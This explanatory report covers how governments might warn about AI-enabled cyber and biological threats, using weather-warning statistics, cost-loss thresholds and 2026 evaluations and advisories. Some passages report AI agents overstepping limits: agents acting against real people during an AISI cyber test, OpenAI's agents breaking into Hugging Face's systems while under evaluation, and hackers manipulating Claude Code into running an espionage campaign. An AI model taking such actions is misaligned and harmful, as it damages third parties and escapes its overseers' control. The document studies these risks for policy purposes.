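# How governments should signal rising AI-enabled threats: levels, false alarms and response

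## What a warning is and how its errors are counted

A public warning is a message about a danger that reaches people early enough for them to protect themselves. Governments have long issued warnings about storms, floods, epidemics and accidents at nuclear plants. They now also warn about AI-enabled threats, meaning harm that people cause, or could cause, with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Criminals and hostile states can use AI systems to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the same systems could help someone commit fraud or work on a biological weapon. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

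A warning is useful only if it changes what its recipients do. A recipient is any person or organisation that the agency issuing the warning wants to act. Protective action is whatever the recipient does in response to reduce harm, such as taking shelter from a tornado or installing a software update. Sociologists have studied why people heed some warnings and ignore others since about 1960, and weather services have scored their own warnings for decades. Warnings about AI are too new to have been studied as much, so it makes sense to start with the older work.

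### From detection to protective action

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies for the US government's emergency management agency. It divides a warning system into detection, management and response. Detectors monitor the hazard and predict what it will do. Managers interpret the prediction, decide whether to warn, and write and send the message. Recipients interpret the message and may or may not act on it.

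A British warning from April 2026 went through the same steps. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was much better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. Two ministers decided that businesses should know. In an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) asked company boards to discuss cyber risk, get certified under a basic security scheme and sign up for a free alert service, but left the companies to decide whether to act.

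Things can go wrong at every step. Detectors may miss the hazard, or see it and hesitate to report it. Mileti and Sorensen found that scientists' concern about being wrong had delayed notice to emergency managers in past disasters. Detectors may also report in terms that managers can't use. A volcanologist may describe tremors under a mountain when the official wants to know where the lava will flow and how soon. A minister who receives a model's score on a set of hacking tasks has much the same problem, because the score doesn't show which firms attackers will target.

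Mileti and Sorensen describe the decision to warn as one of the least understood parts of the process. It is often unclear who decides and how much certainty that person needs. Officials fear embarrassment, public panic and needless economic disruption. Waiting brings better information but shortens the lead time between the warning and the event.

A warning can leave out information people need. Mileti and Sorensen say a prediction should cover when and where the event will happen, how large it will be, how likely it is and what it will do. In December 2026, US security agencies warned that some current encryption had weaknesses. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agencies did not specify which systems.

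Recipients have to hear the warning, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them, decide what to do and then do it. Some drop out at each stage, so even if 90% of those who reached each stage got through it, only 53% of recipients would act. Mileti and Peek (2000) note in *The social psychology of public response to warnings* that people understand probabilities differently, with some taking 50% as near certainty and others as fairly unlikely. The director of a small firm may believe a warning about AI and hacking but still assume that hackers target only banks, which is presumably why Kendall and Jarvis stressed that criminals would target ordinary companies of every size. A firm can also be persuaded but unable to act, for example because its software supplier no longer issues updates.

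Agencies often don't find out where the warning process broke down. Mileti and Sorensen list monitoring how recipients respond among the most neglected parts of warning systems. Each organisation tends to treat its job as finished once it has informed the next one, so a warning can fail even though everyone did their part well.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

A warning can also pass through all of these steps and be wrong about the hazard. Weather services count such errors by checking, for each occasion, whether the agency warned and whether the event happened. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) sets out the four possible outcomes in a two-by-two table. A hit is an event that the agency warned of, a miss is an event without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning that no event followed. A correct silence,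 which Trainor and colleagues call "all clear", is when the agency does not warn and nothing happens.

Suppose an agency decides each week whether to warn of a serious cyberattack. Over 1,000 weeks, 20 contain an attack. The agency warns in 16 of those 20 weeks and in 98 of the 980 weeks without an attack.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agency warned** | 16 hits | 98 false alarms | 114 |
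| **Agency silent** | 4 misses | 882 correct silences | 886 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Three measures come out of this table:

- The hit rate is the share of events that the agency warned of: 16 / 20 = 80%. Weather services call it the probability of detection.
- The false alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which the agency warned anyway: 98 / 980 = 10%.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turned out to be false alarms: 98 / 114 = 86%.

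The rate divides the 98 false alarms by the number of quiet weeks, and the ratio divides them by the number of warnings. The agency can therefore report that it raises a false alarm in only one quiet week out of ten, while a company on its mailing list complains that six out of seven warnings were false, and both be right.

The gap between 10% and 86% exists because attacks are rare. Quiet weeks outnumber attack weeks by 49 to 1, so a tenth of the quiet weeks is a much bigger number than four-fifths of the attack weeks. Write *p* for the share of weeks with an attack, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate. Then:

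false alarm ratio = *F*(1 − *p*) / [*F*(1 − *p*) + *Hp*]

If attacks came in 200 of the 1,000 weeks instead of 20, an equally skilful agency would score 160 hits and 80 false alarms, and the ratio of false alarms to all warnings would fall to 33%. If attacks came in only 2 weeks, the ratio would be about 98%. With the original 20 attacks and 16 hits, the agency would reach a ratio of 50% only if it raised just 16 false alarms in 980 quiet weeks, a false alarm rate of 1.6%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the original agency makes the right call in 898 of the 1,000 weeks, while an agency that never warned would be right in 980.

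Real tornado warnings closely resemble the invented example. Trainor and colleagues put the false alarm ratio for US warnings at 74% over five years. A forecaster can always lower that ratio by warning less. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for forecasters, cautions that this risks more misses, which the ratio does not count. Deliberate over-warning may be justified where a miss would have very serious consequences, and the forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, gives fog at airports as an example.

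Better detection can reduce false alarms without causing more misses. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, published its own figures in *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*. From October 2007 to March 2011 it issued 522 tornado warnings, of which 83.0% were false alarms. From May 2011 to May 2014 it issued 132, of which 58.3% were false alarms. The hit rate was 70.6% in both periods, and average lead time fell only slightly, from 14.75 minutes to 14.60. The office credits better radar and research into which rotating storms produce tornadoes. These figures come from one office and two periods with different weather, so some of the gain could be luck, but if forecasters had simply warned less, the hit rate would probably have fallen.

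The title of that page uses "rate" for figures that are ratios, and specialists make the same mistake. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier paper in which the same weather researchers had mixed up the two terms. They also checked 26 journal articles that used the terms and found that 10 did not follow the accepted definitions. Anyone who quotes a "false alarm rate" for a warning system should also give the formula.

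A false alarm in the table is also not necessarily a mistake. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which is not a bad purchase just because the house never burns. If the invented agency had attached a 14% chance of attack to each of its 114 warnings, its 16 hits would have matched that forecast almost exactly.

### Three kinds of AI-related warning

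The main government warnings of 2026 came in April, October and December. Kendall and Jarvis dated their letter 15 April. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published his own letter in the *Financial Times* to coincide with it, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, passed the message on to operators of essential services. In October the US National Security Agency (NSA) joined the FBI and others in an advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government (NSA, 2026). On 2 December the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, jointly issued the statement on encryption. NIST, the US standards agency, followed with a short statement on 3 December.

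The April letters warned that a capability was coming. The warning was partly an observation, because the AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, and partly a forecast that frontier models would improve rapidly over the next year and that criminals would benefit. Such a forecast can fail because the capability doesn't arrive, or because it arrives and attackers don't use it. Anyone scoring the forecast has to decide which of these counts as an error, and by what date. The US National Weather Service can score a tornado warning because it specifies an area and a period, whereas the ministers' letter covers the whole economy and has no end date.

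The October advisory warned of attacks already under way, like a tornado warning issued after someone has seen the funnel. The organisations already hit get no lead time, but the others get some. Investigators can check whether the attacks took place, but will find it harder to establish AI's role. The NSA described hackers who combined automated and hands-on work, and such automation need not involve AI.

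The December statement warned that a particular kind of system was weak. The closest natural-hazard equivalent is a crack in a dam. Engineers can confirm that the crack exists, but, as Mileti and Sorensen point out, they can't predict when or how far the dam will fail. A warning like this is right or wrong on the day the agency issues it, whether or not anyone ever attacks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Some readers evidently took the warning to be more alarming than that, because *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts were soon explaining that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

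Of the three, only a warning about attacks fits the two-by-two table without adjustment. If an agency counted all three together, the total would mean very little.

### Where the comparison with weather fails

Unlike a storm, an attacker can read the warning, and may then wait, switch targets or learn something useful from it. This problem is worst for warnings about weak systems, because the details that let a defender fix a weakness also help an attacker exploit it. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA's statement that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Those adversaries would like to know which algorithm to work on first, which is one plausible reason the agencies named none. Soghoian (2026) describes the drawback of withholding details in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. NIST's statement had no technical details, the people who knew more were, as he understood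 it, sworn to secrecy, and the public had to rely on scraps of information. Predicting what people will do was difficult long before AI. In 1990 Mileti and Sorensen could give typical warning times for most of the hazards they reviewed, but they wrote that no proven method existed for predicting terrorism.

There is also no long record of past events. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) tracks hit rates, false alarm ratios and lead times from 1986 to 2016. The Birmingham office alone had 522 warnings to learn from in three and a half years. A handful of warnings is too few to estimate a false alarm ratio reliably. An agency's first five warnings would all prove false nearly half the time if its true false alarm ratio were 86%, and still one time in twenty if it were 55%. Waiting for more data may not solve this, because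 the hazard is changing. Kendall and Jarvis cite an AI Security Institute estimate that frontier model capabilities double every four months. At that pace, they would double three times in a year, and last year's record would describe a much weaker threat.

Finally, a warning can be counted as a false alarm because it worked. A tornado touches down whether or not people take shelter, so the warning is still counted as a hit. A company that patches its software may prevent the attack altogether, in which case the warning is counted as a false alarm. In the invented example, suppose recipients act on the 16 correct warnings and stop half of those attacks without anyone noticing. The record would then show 8 hits, 4 misses and 106 false alarms. The false alarm ratio would rise from 86% to 93%, and the hit rate would fall from 80% to 67%. If recipients stopped all 16 attacks this way, the agency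 would appear to have a hit rate of zero.

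## What evidence governments have of AI-enabled threats

Most public evidence of growing AI-enabled threats comes from tests of what AI models can do, statements by the companies that make them, and investigations of past attacks. Tests can come months before any harm but don't establish whether harm will follow, while investigations can establish this only after the first victims have been harmed.

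### Capability tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), whose results prompted the British ministers' letter of April 2026, measures hacking ability mainly by the length of the tasks a model can finish on its own. It explains the method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its researchers keep a suite of self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. They timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and rely on expert estimates for the rest. They use a model's successes and failures to work out how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task. This limit makes old and new models comparable but understates what the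 new ones can do.

AISI then fits a growth curve to the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The ministers' figures, in techUK's summary, were four months and eight, and they described "frontier model capabilities" in general, not the length of hacking tasks. The ministers may have rounded 4.7 down, or they may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos. Other groups' results are similar. From the data of METR, a research non-profit, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Small differences in doubling time add up over a year:

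| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Ministers' letter, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |

Excluding the oldest, the estimates differ by almost a factor of two after a year. AISI cautions that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. The curve is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them would change the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

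The more serious problem is that the tasks have become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. When a model passes every task, the test gives only a lower limit on its ability. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the earlier trend by a wide margin, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

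AISI's harder tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, but nobody was defending the network. On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives results from a tougher range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Both of these OpenAI models took over the network in all the runs they completed, but the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The five hours is presumably the time of the fastest run, because *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives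 a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed the result with a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The test doesn't show that the models could do the same to a real company. Zorz lists AISI's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. The network was small and ran entirely on its own premises, which is unusual now that most organisations use cloud services. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. But the models might have been more dangerous with a larger budget or a human helper.

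Tests give defenders some lead time. AISI tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic deployed it, and Anthropic can watch how customers use the model and cut off those who misuse it. It could not do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. After a closed model gets a worrying test result, defenders may therefore have roughly half a year before criminals can download an equally capable one. AISI warns that the gap may not hold for jumps in capability as large as the one Mythos made.

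Governments only partly control this evidence. AISI designs the tests but depends on companies for early access to their models. Testing can also stop. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its highest-risk tests and resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). British officials later said that AI-assisted attacks began rising in September, during the pause.

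### What companies disclose

The companies that build frontier models can see what a model does before any outsider can. Once the model is on sale, they can also see what customers ask it to do, and they decide how much of this information to share.

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and more than 100 other signatories. The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. The letter contains no data or probabilities, so a government that already had AISI's results learned little from it except that the industry agreed. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) that the signatories made no commitments and set themselves no deadlines.

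The letter's signatories asked governments to pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that can't afford it, and to give more defenders access to powerful AI. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so some of that money would presumably go to them. Others, such as Citi, Visa and General Motors, are more likely to be buyers and had less reason to exaggerate. The signatories are also not entirely separate from the government's own evidence, because SpecterOps, a security company that signed the letter, helped AISI build Zero Energy.

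Commercial interest can lead a company to exaggerate a threat or play it down. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking may impress customers and investors, because it implies that the model is very capable. But a company that reports misuse admits that its safeguards failed, and it may invite regulation. Officials can't correct for this by discounting every warning equally, because a company may overstate what its models can do and understate how people have misused them.

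Evidence about biological misuse depends heavily on AI companies' own definitions. Several companies set capability thresholds in their safety policies and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), OpenAI rated the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk from GPT-4o as low in 2024, but by December it rated the risk from its o1 model as medium. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a CBRN weapon. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

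Both companies were no longer confident that their models weren't that dangerous. This is weaker evidence than proof of danger, but it is available earlier. That may be the right time to add safeguards, since they would come too late if companies waited for proof of a biological weapon. Such evidence is harder to turn into a public warning, because each company wrote its own threshold, ran most of the tests and chose when to announce the result, and another company's "high" risk may mean something else.

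### Attacks that have already happened

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published by Anthropic in November, describes how hackers manipulated the company's programming tool, Claude Code, into doing most of the work of breaking into computer networks. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SecureWorld, in *Anthropic* (2025), puts the automated share of the work at 80–90% and reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

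Outsiders could check very little of this. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all available off the shelf and that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion such as the addresses of the attacking computers. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that another organisation that finds the same traces can infer that the same hackers got in. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". That is unfair if Anthropic's account is accurate, because a state's use of AI for most of an espionage campaign is important news. But even an accurate account is of limited use as a warning if its recipients can't tell whether they were victims.

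A year later governments had cases of their own. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, dated 30 November 2026, covers programs that use AI agents to carry out stages of a cyberattack. CISA named five of these frameworks, including ARTEX, and wrote that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers were exploiting the same kinds of weakness as before, but faster and against more organisations.

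*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. Without a count or a range, nobody outside CISA can tell whether the problem is growing, or check next spring whether the alert helped. CISA may have had reasons to keep the figure from attackers, but it could have given a rough comparison with earlier months.

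Other agencies' findings support CISA's. A week before the alert, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*), and the FBI published another on 5 December. These reports aren't fully independent. Canada's cyber agency contributed to CISA's alert, and CISA referred readers to the NCSC, the FBI, Google and Microsoft, so some of these organisations may have been describing the same campaigns. Still, so many reports would be hard to explain if the attacks were rare.

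This kind of evidence is the most certain governments get, at least about whether an attack took place. It depends on victims noticing and reporting attacks, and on agencies deciding to publish. NCSC officials announced the rise on 24 November but said it began in September, up to twelve weeks earlier.

### From a capability to an attack

A test on a simulated network can show that a model is able to break in. For a real attack to happen, someone also has to want to carry it out, get hold of a capable model that will cooperate, and find a target with a weakness the model can exploit.

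Intent is the condition that AI affects least. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Many people already want to steal money or data, but far fewer want to release a pathogen, and those who do also need materials and laboratory skills. An AI model's alarming score on a biology test may therefore be followed by many years without an attack.

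Access is changing faster. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks used with cheap open models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. The cheaper model was weaker, but an attacker trying thousands of targets doesn't need the best one.

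Whether targets stay exposed depends on the defenders. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a speech that AI was helping software makers find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of the Linux operating system's core had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A patch protects only the organisations that install it, and anyone can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes.

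The British warnings of 2026 show how long it can take for a new capability to lead to attacks. The ministers sent their letter in April. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record patching but no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, officials still had no evidence that exploitation was rising in step with the flaws, and anyone judging the April letter that day could have called it a false alarm. Three weeks later, after the NCSC's announcement, it looked more like a correct warning, with a lead time of about five months.

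The NCSC's evidence only partly supports the ministers' April letter. The NCSC counted AI-assisted attacks, and that number could rise while the total stayed the same if criminals had simply switched to new tools. The NCSC also said that the tools gave attackers no new capability, whereas the letter was about a model far more capable than any before it. The ministers were right about the general direction and in their advice, because the attackers targeted the familiar weaknesses that basic security measures address.

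### Proposals for better evidence

Ortega proposes a law requiring companies to report incidents. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a technical user who isn't a security expert find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and require other companies to fix the same problem. Ortega bases these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

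Such a law would have required Anthropic to report the 2025 espionage campaign at once and given the agency a way to ask for the missing details. But the definition of an incident is so broad that the agency might get more reports than it can handle, since almost any trick that gets past a model's safeguards weakens one of the company's claims. The definition also rewards companies for making few or vague claims, because they then have less to report. Open-weight models leave a bigger gap because their developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Ortega accepts that users and other software developers may have to report incidents too.

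The proposal also covers only models that a company has released to the public. While OpenAI was evaluating a group of its agents in the summer of 2026, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, describes the case in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). The agents took more than 17,000 actions, and OpenAI didn't realise for several days that they were its own. A 24-hour deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped during those days.

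*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) starts with the systems that companies use internally and focuses more on what happens after someone finds a danger. "Finders", such as company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators, would send reports in a standard format to a coordinator. The coordinator would rank them by severity and pass each one to a group of "defenders" responsible for that kind of threat, with a response plan ready. This addresses the poor handovers that Mileti and Sorensen found in older warning systems.

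To help rank the reports, Mehta proposes a measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the effective computing power used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy and *R* its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's leading model. A model with half the leader's autonomy and a tenth of its reach would score a twentieth of *C*. The relative scale makes it easy to compare models at one moment, but it hides change over time. If every model became twice as autonomous, the leader would still have an *A* of 1. Mehta would also track test thresholds and benchmark trends, which should show some of what the formula leaves out.

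Mehta suggests that in the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, could receive the reports, and CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, could do the technical work. Mehta concedes that neither can force companies to report AI incidents, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. The companies with the most to hide could stay out. A single office that held reports of how to misuse many companies' models would also be an attractive target for spies.

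Easterly's proposal needs no new law or agency. She wants the US government to convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. A classified assessment would go to one White House official who could order more tests or an emergency response. She bases the idea on a partnership between CISA and technology companies that she helped to build. She calls that partnership "imperfect", and it lacked a weekly schedule and someone obliged to act.

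Naming one responsible official is probably the best part of the proposal, because often nobody knows who decides whether to warn. The case for the council relies heavily on hindsight, though. Easterly cites the signs that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown, but judging how useful such signs are also requires counting the times when no disaster followed similar ones. The companies would be helping to judge their own products, and a classified assessment wouldn't reach the firms that need to patch their software. A group that meets weekly to imagine the worst plausible explanation will also sometimes believe it, and at the invented agency's 10% false alarm rate, it would send the White House about five false alarms a year.

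## How likely a threat must be before an agency warns

Whether five false alarms a year are too many depends on how much harm each one does and how much a missed attack would do. Meteorologists weigh the two with the cost-loss rule, which gives the lowest probability at which a warning is worth acting on.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a company hears that an attack may be coming. It can take protective action at a cost *C*, or do nothing and risk a loss *L*. *L* includes only the damage that the action would prevent. If an attack would cost 50 million and the action would prevent three-fifths of that, *L* is 30 million.

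Let *p* be the probability of the attack. Acting costs *C* whether or not the attack comes. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting is cheaper when *C* is less than *pL*, so the agency should warn when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

With *C* = 2 million and *L* = 30 million, the threshold is 6.7%. At that probability, the company would break even over 15 warnings, spending 30 million on protective action and averting one loss of 30 million. The agency would have been right to issue all 15, even though 14 would be false alarms.

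*The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams* (Brooks, 2020) expresses the same rule in terms of errors. A recipient should act when *p* exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Here a false alarm costs 2 million and a miss costs 28 million, because the company loses 30 million but saves the 2 million it would have spent on protection. The threshold is again 2/30, or 6.7%.

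The *p* in the rule is the probability that a given recipient will be attacked. An agency may be nearly certain that criminals will attack somebody next month, but if they will hit 50 companies out of 10,000 and nobody knows which, *p* is only 0.5% for each company. A company with 30 million at stake should spend no more than 150,000 on protection. Warnings to a whole economy should therefore ask mainly for cheap measures. Kendall and Jarvis mostly did this in their April letter.

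### Adding the cost of lost credibility

A false alarm may also make recipients less willing to believe the next warning. Suppose that each one costs *K* in lost credibility. A warning then costs *C* for certain, plus *K* with probability 1 − *p*. The agency should warn when *C* + (1 − *p*)*K* is less than *pL*, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*L* + *K*)

The threshold rises from 6.7% to 9.7% when *K* = 1 million, to 20% when *K* = 5 million, and to 30% when *K* = 10 million.

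A sensible value for *K* is hard to choose, but it helps to think of it in terms of how false alarms change companies' behaviour. A company that acts on a correct warning saves 28 million. If each false alarm makes a company about 3.6 percentage points less likely to act on the next correct warning, and does no other damage, then *K* is 1 million. An official who expects a bigger drop should use a higher threshold.

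Misses can damage credibility too. If each miss costs *M* in lost trust, the threshold becomes (*C* + *K*) / (*L* + *K* + *M*). In the example, an *M* of 14 million would bring it back down to 6.7%. Officials who count only the trust lost to false alarms will set the threshold too high. They have had little evidence to help them estimate these losses. Brooks and Correia wrote in 2018 that they knew of no work estimating the cost of either kind of error in tornado warnings.

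### One warning, many thresholds

Recipients have different costs and losses, so they need different thresholds. Here are three invented ones, where *C* is the cost of a week's protection:

| Recipient and action | *C* | *L* | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic requiring a second login step | 10,000 | 5 million | 0.2% |
| Company from the example above | 2 million | 30 million | 6.7% |
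| Factory stopping production to isolate its machines | 3 million | 10 million | 30% |

If the probability of an attack is 10% for each of them, the clinic and the company should act and the factory should keep working. An agency that only says "warning" or "no warning" can't tell them this. If it publishes a probability, or even a rough range, each recipient can apply its own threshold.

Brooks also shows that a yes-or-no warning can help only recipients whose threshold for acting lies between the share of periods without a warning in which an event happens anyway and the share of warnings that prove correct. For the invented agency with 20 attacks in 1,000 weeks, attacks came in 4 of the 886 weeks without a warning (0.5%) and 16 of the 114 weeks with one (14%). The clinic's threshold is below this range, so it should keep the second login step on all the time. The factory's threshold is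 above the range, so it should ignore this agency's warnings unless they come with more specific information.

The company is inside the range. Without warnings, it would lose 600 million over the 1,000 weeks, assuming all 20 attacks hit it. If it acted on every warning, it would spend 228 million on protection and lose 120 million in the four missed attacks, for a total of 348 million. It would therefore save 252 million by acting on the warnings, even though 86% of them are false.

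### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

Signal detection theory explains why an agency usually can't reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time. Suppose analysts turn each week's evidence into a single score, and the agency warns whenever the score passes a threshold. Scores tend to be higher in weeks with an attack, but some quiet weeks look threatening and some attacks give little sign beforehand. Raising the threshold therefore leads to fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both, the agency needs evidence that separates attack weeks from quiet weeks more clearly.

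Brooks and Correia measure this separation as *d′*, the number of standard deviations between the two groups' average scores. They assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. On that assumption, the invented agency's hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 10% give a *d′* of about 2.1. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 weeks if the agency moved its threshold, or kept its hit rate and got better evidence.

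| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Cost to the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low threshold | 19 | 1 | 294 | 94% | 656 million |
| Original threshold | 16 | 4 | 98 | 86% | 348 million |
| Threshold from the cost-loss rule | 14 | 6 | 48 | 77% | 304 million |
| High threshold | 11 | 9 | 20 | 65% | 332 million |
| Better evidence (*d′* = 3.0) | 16 | 4 | 15 | 48% | 182 million |

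An agency that followed the cost-loss rule and warned whenever *p* passed 6.7% would still have a false alarm ratio of 77%. The ratio is below 93% because most of its warnings would come when *p* was well above the threshold. If criticism then led the agency to raise its threshold until the ratio fell to 65%, its record would look better but the company would be worse off. Better evidence helps far more than any change of threshold.

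### What US forecasters did after 2011

The National Weather Service has both raised and lowered its threshold for tornado warnings. Brooks and Correia find that performance improved in the early 1990s, probably because of new radar, and that forecasters then began warning on weaker evidence in the late 1990s. This caught many more tornadoes with a small increase in false alarms. The agency accepted this trade-off. In explaining why it was missing its 2005 target for false alarms, it cited surveys in which emergency managers and the media called a higher false-alarm ratio "tolerable" if warnings came earlier and caught more tornadoes.

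In the spring of 2011, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama in a single day and another devastated Joplin, Missouri. Reviews afterwards blamed false alarms for some of the public's complacency, and forecasters began to wait for stronger evidence before issuing warnings. The figures below come from the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) and *NOAA's NWS National Performance Measures*, and, for 2011 and 2015, from The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

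| Period | Hit rate | False alarm ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003–2004 | 77% | 75% |
| 2005–2006 | 75% | 78% |
| 2011 | 75% | 73% |
| 2015 | 58% | 70% |

The average lead time for tornado warnings fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to 8 in 2015. Brooks and Correia use a stricter hit rate, which counts only warnings issued before the tornado touched down. That rate averaged 24% in 1986–1989, 66% in 2005–2011 and 53% in 2012–2016.

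Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) cover later years, up to 2022, in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. They found that the agency had not met its goal for the hit rate, currently 72%, since the 2011 fiscal year. It had met its goal for the false alarm ratio, currently 71% or less, in nine years out of twelve. The agency still warns often, with 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025 (Graham, 2026).

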